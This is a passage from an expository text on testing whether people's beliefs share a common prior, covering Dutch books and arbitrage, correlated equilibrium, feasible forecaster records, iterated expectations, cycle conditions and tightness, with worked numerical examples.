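The universal and full-support versions are equivalent if nobody ever rules out the actual state. Samet (1996) makes this assumption in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, so every type gives positive probability to every state in its cell. A component then cannot contain only part of anyone's cell, so every component consists of whole cells of the meet. If a common prior gives one state positive probability, it must do the same for every state that anyone cannot distinguish from it. These links connect all the states in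 a cell of the meet, so a universal common prior must have full support. If the meet also has only one cell, as in the five-box example, all three versions give the same result.

Samet also proves that, under this assumption, each cell of the meet has at most one common prior. The common priors of the whole model are the weighted averages of these priors.

When some types give their own state probability zero, the test's result can depend on whether that zero is exact. Suppose Ben instead gave state 2 probability 0.01 in the cell {1, 2}, and state 3 probability 0.01 in {3, 4}. The distribution (0.495, 0.005, 0.005, 0.495) would be a common prior with full support, and Ben would expect to lose a cent on the bet he accepted with zeros. If his zeros came from rounding, the acceptable bet is weak evidence against a common prior. In the first example, by contrast, both people would still expect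 to gain at least 50 cents in {3, 4} if person 2 moved one percentage point from state 3 to state 4.

A computer can run the full-support test using the linear equations from the basic test, in which each type's weight is its prior probability. Among the solutions, we look for the one whose smallest weight is largest. If that weight is zero, as in both four-state examples here, there is a common prior but none with full support. To look for a universal common prior, we solve the equations separately for each component that contains no smaller component.

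Many authors assume full support from the start. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives every cell positive prior probability so that Bayes' rule always determines what a person believes. This is natural when the analyst derives the types from a prior. If she starts with the types instead, full support is a substantive claim about people's beliefs, and she can test it by looking for an acceptable bet.

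## Finding an outsider's sure profit

In the tests so far, people bet with one another and share the expected gains. An outsider could instead deal with each person separately and keep part of those gains. Economists call a risk-free profit arbitrage. A Dutch book is a set of contracts, each attractive to the person offered it, that together guarantee an outsider such a profit.

Philosophers first used Dutch books to criticise the beliefs of a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who remarked in passing that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book. Suppose a woman gives rain and dry weather a probability of 60% each. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost her $1.20 and always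 pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

### One person, before and after she learns something

A similar argument explains why only the averages of a person's types should count as her priors. In Hellman and Pintér's example, a person has the cells {1, 2} and {3}, and in the first cell she gives state 1 probability 0.9 and state 2 probability 0.1. The distribution (0.1, 0, 0.9) is not an average of her types. Suppose she held it anyway before she learned her cell.

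Consider a contract that costs her $1 in state 1, pays her $9 in state 2 and pays nothing in state 3. Once she knows her cell, she expects to break even, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. Before that, she expects to lose 10 cents, because she gives state 1 probability 0.1 and state 2 probability 0. An outsider can exploit the difference in two steps.

1. Before she learns her cell, he sells her the reverse contract, (1, −9, 0), for 5 cents. She thinks it is worth 10 cents.
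2. After she learns her cell, he pays her 1 cent to take the original contract, (−1, 9, 0), which she now thinks is worth nothing either way.

The two contracts cancel in every state, and she has lost 4 cents.

Hellman and Pintér call a distribution a money pump if some contract has a negative expected value under it, though none of the person's types expects to lose from that contract. They prove that a distribution is a money pump exactly when it is not an average of her types. A prior is an average of her types, so if no type expects a loss from a contract, its expected value under the prior cannot be negative. If a distribution is not an average of her types, the separation theorem gives a contract that is worth less under the distribution than under any type. Adding or subtracting a fixed payment then makes the contract worth at least zero to every type and less than zero under the distribution.

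The two-step trade assumes that at an earlier stage she held the distribution and was willing to bet on it. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, accepts Bayes' rule only as a constraint on the bets a person would take at one time, not as a theory of how she learns. Hellman and Pintér also offer a reading that needs no earlier stage, in which the distribution belongs to a second person who has no private information. He and the first person could then trade directly, and he would expect to gain while she would never expect to lose.

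### A group whose members are each consistent

No one in the group examples would accept Ramsey's sure-loss tickets, because each type is an ordinary probability distribution. An outsider may still profit from the group as a whole. Lehrer and Samet show that a Dutch book against a group exists exactly when the group has an agreeable bet, and the proof needs only two conversions.

Suppose the group has an agreeable bet. The outsider arranges it and charges each type half of its expected gain. The bet's payments sum to zero, so the outsider keeps all the charges in every state. Every type still expects to gain the other half.

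Now suppose the outsider has a Dutch book. In each state, the group loses what the outsider earns. If the members instead sign the same contracts among themselves and share that amount equally, their payments sum to zero. Each member receives more in every state than under the original contracts, so each still expects to gain.

The four-state example with the bet (2, −1, 4, −3) shows the first conversion. The outsider charges each person half of what they expect to gain. Person 1 always expects to gain 50 cents and pays 25. Person 2 expects to gain 50 cents in {1, 4} and a dollar in {2, 3}, so he pays 25 cents in {1, 4} and 50 cents in {2, 3}.

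| State | Person 1 receives | Person 2 receives | Outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.75 | −$2.25 | $0.50 |
| 2 | −$1.25 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 3 | $3.75 | −$4.50 | $0.75 |
| 4 | −$3.25 | $2.75 | $0.50 |

The outsider needs only the table of types, not an opinion about which state is likely. She must sign contracts with both people, because with only person 1's contract she would lose $1.75 in state 1 and $3.75 in state 3.

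A finite group therefore has a common prior exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Being open to one is a milder criticism than Ramsey's, because the woman with the two tickets bears the whole loss herself, whereas person 1 gains $3.75 in state 3 and has nothing to regret. Lehrer and Samet also point out that the outsider matters less here, because a group with an agreeable bet already expects to create gains out of nothing, while a single person needs somebody else to take her money.

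An outsider can test whether her own beliefs are a common prior by looking for a contract on which every type exactly breaks even but she expects to profit. Corrao and Morris prove that her distribution is a common prior if and only if no such contract exists. In the five-box example, person 1 could have started from the prior (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4). An outsider with that prior could offer person 2 a contract that pays him $2 if the coin is in box 3 and costs him $1 if it is in box 4 or 5. He breaks even because he considers those boxes equally likely. She expects to gain 1/2 × 1 − 1/6 × 2, or about 17 cents, so her distribution is not a common prior.

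### Agreeing on one event

Sometimes an outsider knows what each person can distinguish but not the probabilities. In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet (2011) asked when people whose information is known in this way could have a common prior and common knowledge that they give some event the same probability, excluding the trivial cases of 0 and 1.

Their condition requires a finite set of states, F, at which it is common knowledge that nobody can tell whether the event has happened. This must remain true if everybody learns that the state is in F.

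With two people, we can show this is enough by building a loop of states. We start from a state in F where the event happens. Person 1's cell also contains a state in F where it does not, so we move there. Person 2's cell around that state contains another where the event happens, so we move there next, and keep alternating between the two people's cells. Because F is finite, the path eventually returns to an earlier state and forms a loop. We give every state on the loop the same probability. Each person's cells then divide the loop into pairs, with the event happening in one state of each pair, so both people always give it probability 1/2. In cells that the loop misses, the prior imposes no condition, and we can choose types that also give 1/2.

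In 2015, Chen, Lehrer, Li, Samet and Shmaya studied the question for larger groups. An example with three firms shows that the condition no longer works. Suppose each firm privately receives good or bad news, and a project succeeds exactly when at least two firms have good news. The eight combinations are the corners of a cube, and each firm knows only which of two opposite faces the true corner is on. Every face contains both successes and failures, so no firm can tell whether the project will succeed.

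Suppose it were nevertheless common knowledge that all three firms assign success the same probability q, whatever their news. An outsider could offer each firm a contract to trade, at price q, a claim that pays $1 if the project succeeds. A firm with good news would sell her a claim, and a firm with bad news would buy one from her. Every firm would expect to break even.

| Firms with good news | Project | Claims the outsider buys | Claims she sells | Her profit |
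|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Succeeds | 3 | 0 | 3(1 − q) |
| 2 | Succeeds | 2 | 1 | 1 − q |
| 1 | Fails | 1 | 2 | q |
| 0 | Fails | 0 | 3 | 3q |

The outsider profits in every case. Under a common prior, her average profit would be zero, because each firm's average is zero. So the firms cannot have both a common prior and this kind of agreement. The trade works because the firms with good news are too pessimistic about the project and those with bad news are too optimistic.

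### Arbitrage in games

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, looked for arbitrage in players' choices. An observer watches a game and offers the players side bets. A player who chooses one strategy over another presumably expects it to pay at least as much. She should therefore accept a bet that pays her the chosen strategy's payoff minus the other's, given what the other players actually do. If the difference is negative, she pays the observer.

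In one of their examples, from the economist Douglas Bernheim, Row chooses T, M or B and Column chooses L, C or R. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| M | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| B | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Every strategy has a justification. Row should play T if she expects R, and Column should play R if he expects B. Row should play B if she expects L, and Column should play L if he expects T.

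Suppose the observer bets with any player who chooses T, B, L or R, comparing that strategy with both of the player's alternatives. If the outcome is T and R, Row earns 7, where M would have earned 5 and B nothing, so the observer pays Row 2 + 7 = 9. Column earns nothing, where C would have earned 5 and L would have earned 7, so Column pays the observer 5 + 7 = 12. The observer keeps 3. She also keeps 3 at the other three corners of the table, and 1 whenever exactly one player chooses the middle strategy. She earns nothing only when the players choose M and C. Each player who avoids the middle strategy is betting on outguessing the other, and the observer profits because they cannot both succeed.

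Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if the observer has no set of side bets that makes a profit there and never loses elsewhere. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws an outcome from a probability distribution over the game's outcomes and privately tells each player her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player then expects to gain by doing something else, provided that the others follow their instructions.

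Nau's book illustrates the idea with a couple who would like to go out together, although he prefers a boxing match and she prefers the ballet. If they let a coin toss decide, neither wants to ignore the result and go alone. Following the coin is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently.

The proof uses a result related to Farkas's lemma. Either the observer can combine non-negative amounts of the side bets so that she never loses money overall and makes some at the outcome in question, or there are probabilities, positive at that outcome, under which no player expects to lose on any side bet. This means that no player expects to gain by switching strategies, so the probabilities are a correlated equilibrium.

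Aumann derived correlated equilibrium in 1987 by assuming that rational players share a prior. Nau and McCardle do not assume a shared prior, but conclude that players who leave the observer no arbitrage must act as if they had one. Suppose the players avoid only strategies that make no sense on their own, or that make sense only if somebody else plays such a strategy. Then T, B, L and R all survive, because each player may have a different prior about what the other will do. Only the requirement that nobody can exploit the group as a whole rules them out.

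The observer's bets measure beliefs correctly only if each player values an extra dollar equally in every state. According to Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*, when players are risk-averse, the common prior applies to their risk-neutral probabilities, which are their true probabilities multiplied by the relative value of an extra dollar in each state.

Suppose a farmer gives hail probability 10%, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after hail as otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for hail and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for no hail. Scaled to sum to 1, these are about 18% and 82%, so she would pay up to about 18 cents for a small claim worth a dollar after hail. Her neighbour also gives hail probability 10%, but he is fully insured, so a dollar is worth the same to him either way and he values the claim at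 10 cents. An outsider can buy the claim from him at 11 cents, sell it to her at 17 cents and keep 6 cents for certain, even though the two agree about the chance of hail. Using a Dutch book as evidence about beliefs therefore requires asking people for their probabilities or keeping the stakes unrelated to their other risks.

### A record of reported probabilities

An analyst often doesn't know the partitions or the types, and may have only a record of the probabilities people reported over many rounds. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, call such a record feasible if some common prior, combined with some pattern of private information, would produce each combination of reports as often as it occurs. With one forecaster, the only requirement is that her average report equals the prior probability of the event. With two, each forecaster's reports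 also limit what the other's can be.

Suppose two forecasters each give an event a probability of 1/4 in half of the rounds and 3/4 in the other half, and they give opposite answers in a fraction d of the rounds. Each forecaster's reports average 1/2. If d is 1, each always knows the other's figure and they openly disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out for forecasters with a common prior. A common prior also rules out every other d above 1/2.

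At d = 1/2, under one suitable prior, the event always happens when both forecasters say 3/4, never happens when both say 1/4, and happens half the time when they differ. When one forecaster says 3/4, the other agrees half the time, so the event's probability is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The calculation for 1/4 is similar. For smaller d, the outcome need not be certain when they agree.

Now let d be 0.6. An outsider trades claims that pay $1 if the event happens. The outsider sells one to forecaster 1 for 75 cents whenever he says 3/4, and buys one from forecaster 2 for 25 cents whenever she says 1/4.

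| Forecaster 1 says | Forecaster 2 says | Share of rounds | Outsider's trades | Her worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.3 | Sells and buys | +$0.50 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.2 | Sells | −$0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | Buys | −$0.25 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 | None | $0 |

When she sells and buys in the same round, the two claims cancel and she keeps $0.50. When she only sells, the worst case is that the event happens and she pays a dollar, for a net loss of $0.25. When she only buys, the worst case is that the event does not happen, and she again loses $0.25. Her average profit is at least 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = $0.05 a round. For any d, the same trades guarantee her an average of at least (d − 1/2)/2 dollars a round.

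If both forecasters' figures came from one prior, each would break even on these trades on average, and so would the analyst. Because she instead makes 5 cents at their expense, she can conclude, without knowing any outcomes, that at least one forecaster's figures would not match the frequency of the event. She cannot tell which forecaster it is.

Forecasters can give opposite answers less often when their reports are closer to 0 or 1. If the two possible reports are r and 1 − r, with r above 1/2, opposite answers can make up at most 2(1 − r) of the rounds. Forecasters who say 10% or 90% can disagree in at most a fifth of rounds, and those who say 1/3 or 2/3 in at most two-thirds. At that two-thirds limit, a forecaster who says 2/3 should expect the other to say 1/3.

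A short record can exceed the limit by chance. If the true rate of opposite answers were exactly 1/2, about one record in ten would have a rate of 60% or more after 50 rounds. With 400 rounds, fewer than one in 10,000 would. If a record that combines different kinds of question fails, the forecasters' reports on at least one kind fail too, because a mixture of feasible records is always feasible. But a combined record can pass even when the reports on one kind fail.

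### The general condition for two forecasters

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found the general condition in 1995, while studying how to combine the opinions of experts who rely on different sources. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two reports, and choose any set A of values for the first and any set B for the second. A record is feasible exactly when, for every choice of A and B,

E[x₁ when x₁ is in A] − E[x₂ when x₂ is in B] ≤ P(x₁ is in A and x₂ is not in B),

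and the same holds with the forecasters' roles exchanged. Here each E is an average over all rounds that counts zero in the rounds where the report lies outside the set. The case above takes A = {3/4} and B = {1/4}. At d = 0.6, the left side is 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.2.

Arieli and colleagues prove in a few lines that the condition is necessary. If the reports come from a common prior, the first average equals the probability that the event happens and x₁ is in A, and the second equals the probability that it happens and x₂ is in B. Their difference is at most the probability that the event happens while x₁ is in A and x₂ is not in B, which is at most the right side. To prove that the condition is also sufficient, they use a theorem by Hans Kellerer about measures with given marginals. For a finite record, this theorem determines when a table can have given row and column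 totals without any entry exceeding a set limit.

They read the condition as a quantitative form of Aumann's theorem. If x₁ is in A exactly when x₂ is in B, then whenever both are true, both are common knowledge. Both right-hand sides are then zero, so the two averages must be equal. If the forecasters only nearly know this about each other, the averages must be nearly equal.

In terms of trade, the outsider sells to forecaster 1 at his own figure whenever it is in A, and buys from forecaster 2 at hers whenever it is in B. The right side is the most she can lose in rounds when she sells a claim without having bought one. She may need to choose A and B with some care. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)*, give a record with these frequencies:

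| Alice says | Bob says | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 9/40 | 1/2 | 9/20 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 19/40 | 0 | 1/40 |
| 19/40 | 1 | 1/40 |

The outsider buys from Bob when he says 1/2 and sells to Alice when she says 9/40 or 3/4. These trades always happen in the same rounds. On average, the outsider receives 381/800 of a dollar per round from Alice and pays Bob 380/800, for a profit of an eighth of a cent. Selling only when Alice's figure is above some threshold would never guarantee a profit, because the outsider has to skip the middle value.

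An analyst with a finite record can use a computer instead of searching for A and B by hand. She treats the probability of the event under each combination of reports as an unknown between 0 and 1. For each figure a forecaster gives, the unknowns must average to that figure over the rounds where he gives it. These conditions are linear equations, and the computer can determine whether they have a solution.

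Passing the test shows only that some common prior could have produced the reports, not what the forecasters believe about each other. At d = 1/2 the record is feasible, but forecaster 1 might be certain that forecaster 2 always gives the opposite figure. An outsider could then profit from bets on forecaster 2's next report. To detect this, the analyst would need to know the forecasters' types.

### More forecasters and more outcomes

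Two forecasters can share a prior even if their figures are independent. Suppose each figure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Sam Gutmann and his colleagues found that a shared prior can produce such figures if the event happens exactly when they sum to more than 1. A forecaster who says 0.7 knows that the event happens if the other figure is above 0.3, which has probability 0.7, so the forecast is correct given what that forecaster knows.

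A third forecaster with an unrelated figure of the same kind makes the record infeasible, although any two of the three pass on their own. Arieli and colleagues let the outsider sell a claim to each forecaster whose figure is above 2/3 and buy one from each whose figure is below 1/3. On average, she receives 2/3 of a dollar more per round than she pays for claims. In some rounds she sells more claims than she buys, and paying out on the extra claims costs her at most 5/9 of a dollar per round on average. Her average profit is therefore at least 1/9 of a dollar per round.

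For any number of forecasters, they prove that a record is feasible exactly when no such scheme guarantees an average profit. The outsider may trade up to one claim with each person, in an amount that depends on that person's figure. The outsider must be able to trade fractions of a claim, since some infeasible records with three forecasters offer no such profit to an outsider who deals only in whole claims and always buys from, or always sells to, the same person. They also show that if forecasters' figures vary and are independent with the same distribution, the record becomes infeasible once there are enough forecasters.

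Morris derived the condition from the no-trade theorem in 2020 and extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes. He added an outsider with no private information, whose beliefs must then be the common prior. Each forecaster may sign only contracts that depend on the outcome and her own report, since the record contains nothing else about her. The outsider knows how often each combination of reports occurs but not how likely each outcome is given those reports, so she must assume the worst outcome for each combination.

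By the minimax theorem, a record is feasible exactly when, for all contracts on which every forecaster breaks even at her own reported probabilities, the outsider's worst-case profits average zero or less. With two outcomes, this is the condition Arieli and colleagues found.

Corrao and Morris's 2021 slides extend the method to outcomes that vary continuously and to other partial records, such as people's expected values for a quantity or only their actions. Many different beliefs could produce the same record, so the outsider offers only contracts that a person would accept under every one of them. If no such contracts earn her an expected profit, a common prior could have produced the record.

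The same test applies to reports of expected values as to probabilities. If the two forecasters had estimated a share of the vote between 0 and 1, and said 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, they could still have given opposite answers in at most half of the rounds. When the record contains actions, the distributions that pass the test are the Bayes correlated equilibria, which extend correlated equilibrium to games where players are also uncertain about facts outside the game.

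## Testing beliefs by repeated expectations and by cycles

The absence of an agreeable bet proves that a common prior exists but does not identify it. Samet found another test that uses only people's present beliefs and also identifies the prior. In his example, Adam and Eve are economists with different information. We ask Eve what return she expects on a stock. Then we ask Adam what he expects her answer to be, ask Eve what she expects his answer to be, and so on. A second sequence of questions starts with Adam.

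Samet proved that each sequence converges to a number that is common knowledge. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, the two sequences converge to the same number, which is the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

### An example where the order matters

Suppose there are four states. Person 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4} and gives each state in a cell probability 1/2. Person 2 has the cells {2, 3} and {1, 4}. He gives state 2 probability 2/3 and state 3 probability 1/3 in the first cell, and gives each state probability 1/2 in the second. The quantity is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere.

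| Who goes first | Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Person 1's expectation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Person 2's expectation of that | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| | Person 1's expectation of that | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
| Person 2 | Person 2's expectation | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| | Person 1's expectation of that | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Once the figure is the same in every state, further expectations cannot change it. The two sequences have different limits, 7/24 and 1/3, so these two people have no common prior. If person 2 gave states 2 and 3 equal probability, both sequences would end at 1/4, the probability of state 2 under the uniform prior.

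Most sequences approach their limit without reaching it. In the original five-box example, take the quantity that is 1 if the coin is in box 1 and 0 otherwise. Person 1 expects 1/3 in {1, 2, 3} and 0 in {4, 5}. Person 2's expectation of Person 1's figure is 1/3 in {1, 2} and 1/9 in {3, 4, 5}. Person 1's expectation of Person 2's figure is then 7/27 in {1, 2, 3} and 1/9 in {4, 5}, and Person 2's next expectation is 7/27 in {1, 2} and 13/81 in {3, 4, 5}. The gap between the two possible figures shrinks by a third at every step, and both approach 1/5.

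### Why the sequences converge

Imagine a token that starts on one of the states. When a person moves it, it lands on a state in her cell with the probability that her type gives that state. Her expectation of a quantity is the quantity's average value where the token lands. To get person 2's expectation of person 1's expectation, we move the token once using person 2's type and then once using person 1's. This random movement is a Markov chain, meaning that the token's next position depends only on its present one.

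Samet assumes, as before, that nobody ever rules out the actual state. If the meet also has only one cell, the token can get from any state to any other in enough moves. Suppose a round of moves takes it to each state with probability at least ε, wherever it starts. Each figure after the round is an average that gives a weight of at least ε to each of the highest and lowest earlier figures. The gap between the highest and lowest figures therefore shrinks to at most 1 − 2ε times its previous size, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

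If there is a common prior p, both orders give the same limit. By the averaging argument behind Aumann's theorem, a person's expectation of a quantity has the same expected value under p as the quantity itself. Every step of either sequence therefore has that expected value, and so does the limit. Since the limit is the same number in every state, it equals that expected value.

For the converse, we find, for each state, the limit for the quantity that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The four limits sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. In the example, this distribution is (7/24, 7/24, 5/24, 5/24) if person 1 goes first and (1/4, 1/3, 1/6, 1/4) if person 2 does.

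The first distribution is a prior for person 1. She knows her own expectation of a quantity, so the sequence that starts with her has the same limit whether we begin with the quantity or with her expectation of it. Any distribution that always gives a quantity and her expectation of it the same expected value is one of her priors. By the same argument, the second distribution is a prior for person 2. If the two distributions are the same, that distribution is a common prior.

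The argument extends to larger groups if everyone keeps getting turns. In the earlier example, any two of the three people have a common prior, but all three do not. If they repeatedly take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, the distribution is (5/14, 5/14, 4/14). In the order 2, 3, 1 it is (6/14, 4/14, 4/14), and in the order 3, 1, 2 it is (6/14, 5/14, 3/14).

In principle, an interviewer could run this test without knowing anyone's cells or types, because each person only reports a number for the actual state. In practice, the answers would depend on people's patience and skill at reasoning about each other as well as on their beliefs. In the betting experiments, many players chose wrongly even when the right choice took only a few steps of such reasoning.

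Her choice of question matters too. In the four-state example, the event {1, 2} gives a limit of 7/12 whoever goes first, so asking about it does not reveal the inconsistency. Asking about each state separately is enough, because every quantity is a weighted sum of the quantities that are 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere.

### When someone rules out the actual state

The sequences can go on changing forever if a type gives its own state probability zero. Di Tillio (2001), in *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs*, gives an example with three states. Person 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3}, and in the first she is certain of state 1. Person 2 has the cells {1} and {2, 3}, and in the second he is certain of state 3. For the quantity that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, the iterated expectations in state 2 are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, although any mixture of states 1 and 3 is a common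 prior.

Samet had suggested that the results would still hold if common knowledge were replaced by common belief, which requires people to be certain rather than to know. Di Tillio showed that this is only partly right. In a second example, with three people and no common prior, a sequence never converges even though every state belongs to a single smallest component. But the test for a common prior still works within each smallest component.

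An analyst can therefore begin by finding the components that contain no smaller one. If a type in such a component rules out its own state, the component has no common prior. Otherwise, she can apply Samet's test to it. Hellman and Pintér's earlier four-state example has no common prior, because its only component contains all four states and person 2 rules out state 3 when it is the actual state.

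### Multiplying odds around a loop

The step-by-step construction of a bet began by carrying weights around a loop of states and finding that they did not match. *From posteriors to priors via cycles* (Rodrigues-Neto, 2009) turned such loops into a complete test of consistent beliefs.

We can move between two states if some person cannot tell them apart. The ratio for a move is that person's probability for the new state divided by her probability for the old one. A cycle is a chain of moves that ends where it began. If all these probabilities are positive and the meet has one cell, a common prior exists exactly when the ratios around every cycle multiply to 1.

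In the four-state example, person 1's move from state 1 to state 2 has ratio 1. Person 2's move from 2 to 3 has ratio 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2. Person 1's move from 3 to 4 and person 2's move from 4 back to 1 both have ratio 1. The product is 1/2 rather than 1, so there is no common prior.

Under a common prior, each ratio is the prior probability of the new state divided by that of the old one, so the ratios around any loop multiply to 1. Conversely, suppose every loop has product 1. We can then assign weights from state to state, as in the construction of the bet, without conflict, because two chains that gave a state different weights would form a loop whose product was not 1. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the common prior.

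We can test Gul's rain example by multiplying the ratios around one cycle. Person 1 knows whether it is raining and thinks person 2 is equally likely to give rain a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. Starting from rain and 0.4, we move to 0.5 with ratio 1, to dry weather with ratio 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, back to 0.4 with ratio 1, and back to rain with ratio 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3. The product is 2/3.

The beliefs would be consistent if person 2 gave rain the same probability whichever figure he held. Rodrigues-Neto proved a general version for two people who can identify the state by pooling their information. They have a common prior if each person's beliefs about which cell the other is in do not depend on her own information.

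### How many loops to check

A model can contain many loops, but most are redundant. In 2012, Rodrigues-Neto worked out a formula for how many need checking for common priors. *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) uses the formula to study consumer choice, with options in place of states and menus in place of cells.

To see where the formula comes from, connect the states in each cell with just enough links to join them, which is one fewer than the number of states in the cell. Across all cells, this takes

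people × states − cells

links. If the meet has one cell, a network without loops needs only one link fewer than the number of states. Each additional link closes one loop, and these are the only loops we need to check. The four-state example has 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 links and needs 3, so there is one loop.

The five-box example has 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 links and needs only 4 to connect the boxes, so there are two loops. One goes from box 1 to box 2 and back, using person 1's odds and then person 2's. The other does the same for boxes 4 and 5. This explains why only one of the two changes to person 2's beliefs in that example made the beliefs inconsistent. Making box 3 more likely in {3, 4, 5} did not change the odds between boxes 4 and 5, but making box 1 twice as likely as box 2 gave the first loop a product of 2.

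Hellwig (2013), in an addendum to *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, showed that checking loops of up to four moves is enough if every cell of each person overlaps every cell of everyone else. Suppose that two people have ten types each and all 100 combinations are possible. There are then 200 − 20 = 180 links, of which 99 are needed to join the states, leaving 81 loops to check.

The linear programme for the same model has 120 unknowns and 202 equations, which a computer can solve easily. In *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), the only unknowns are the prior probabilities of the states. One of its examples has five states and gives a small system whose only solution is (2/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8, 2/8). For a model of that size, multiplying around loops is usually quicker by hand, and a loop that fails shows whose odds conflict and over which states.

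The linear programme works without modification when some probabilities are zero, whereas a zero leaves a ratio undefined in the loop test. It also measures how much everyone could expect to gain from a bet, which the product around a loop does not.

The repeated-expectations test takes the most arithmetic. Hellman (2011) points out in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* that standard numerical methods for Markov chains can find the limiting distributions directly, without computing the sequences step by step.

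### Whether consistency is typical

Some models have no loops to check, so every set of beliefs passes. In *How common are common priors?* (2012), Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet studied when this happens by holding people's partitions fixed and varying their types. The paper is also the first chapter of Hellman's thesis, *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (2012).

Their answer depends on a property they call tightness. Knowledge is tight at a state if giving anyone more information there must also increase what is common knowledge. The partitions are tight if at some state it is common knowledge that knowledge is tight. If the meet has one cell, this means that splitting any cell of anyone's partition would also split the meet.

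In one of their examples, person 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and person 2 has {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Knowledge is tight at state 4, because person 2 already knows the state and person 1 could learn only that it is 4, which would then be common knowledge. It is not tight at state 3, because person 2 could learn to distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 3 without making anything new common knowledge. The partitions are therefore not tight, and the two people could be inconsistent by giving different odds to states 1 and 2.

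If person 2 learns to make that distinction, his cells become {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, and the partitions are tight. The states form a single line, with person 1 linking 1 to 2, person 2 linking 2 to 3, and person 1 linking 3 to 4. Suppose person 1 considers state 2 three times as likely as state 1, person 2 considers state 3 twice as likely as state 2, and person 1 considers state 4 five times as likely as state 3. The weights are then 1, 3, 6 and 30, so the common prior is (1/40, 3/40, 6/40, 30/40). Any other odds would also produce a common prior.

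For a finite model whose meet has one cell, Hellman and Samet give a test that requires only counting. The total number of cells, added up over all the people, is at most

(people − 1) × states + 1,

and the partitions are tight exactly when it equals this number. The shortfall is the number of loops to check. With two people and four states the maximum is five, so the example with limits 7/24 and 1/3, which has four cells, misses tightness by one.

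Hellman and Samet proved that if the partitions of a finite model are tight, every possible set of types has a common prior. If they are not tight, the sets of types with a common prior are nowhere dense, so any region of possible beliefs, however small, contains a smaller region in which no beliefs have a common prior. To prove this, they start from types with a common prior and find a cell that can be split without changing the meet. Shifting a little probability from one part of that cell to the other leaves the types without a common prior.

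Partitions are never tight when every combination of types can occur and at least two people have two or more possible types, as in Harsanyi's original models. The three firms that each receive good or bad news have six cells in total, but tightness would require 17, so 11 loops would have to balance exactly.

An analyst should therefore count cells before testing anyone's beliefs. With tight partitions, a pass is guaranteed, so it is no evidence about where the beliefs came from, and no bet can be agreeable whatever people believe. A pass is unlikely to happen by chance when there are many loops, but beliefs stated in round numbers will then nearly always fail, even if they come from a common prior.

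## Testing beliefs when there are infinitely many states

If two people's information cells link a finite number of states into a single line, and neither person rules out the actual state, they always have a common prior. If the line is infinite, they may have neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet.

Endless lines of states arise in simple situations. In Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989), person 1 may receive some news. If she does, her computer automatically emails person 2, his computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with a small probability, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each person then sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

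State 1 is the state with no news and no messages. In state 2 the network loses the first message, in state 3 it loses the second, and so on. Person 1 cannot distinguish states 2 and 3, because her computer has sent one message in both. Her cells are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, and person 2's are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, and so on. The meet of the two partitions has a single cell, so the news never becomes common knowledge, however many messages get through.

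As in finite models, we can give state 1 a weight of 1 and use each person's odds to work out the weights of the other states, one after another along the line. The line has no loops, so the weights never conflict. If the network loses a tenth of all messages, each state from state 3 onwards has 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The weights then have a finite total, and dividing by it gives a common prior. With other beliefs the total can be infinite, and then the weights can't be scaled to give a common prior.

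### A model with no common prior and no bet

Feinberg used the same cells for his counterexample, which Hellman works through in a 2012 discussion paper. Person 2 gives even odds in all his cells. Person 1 does too, except in the cells that begin with states 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, where she considers the first state twice as likely as the second. The weight therefore halves in each of those cells and stays the same in all the others.

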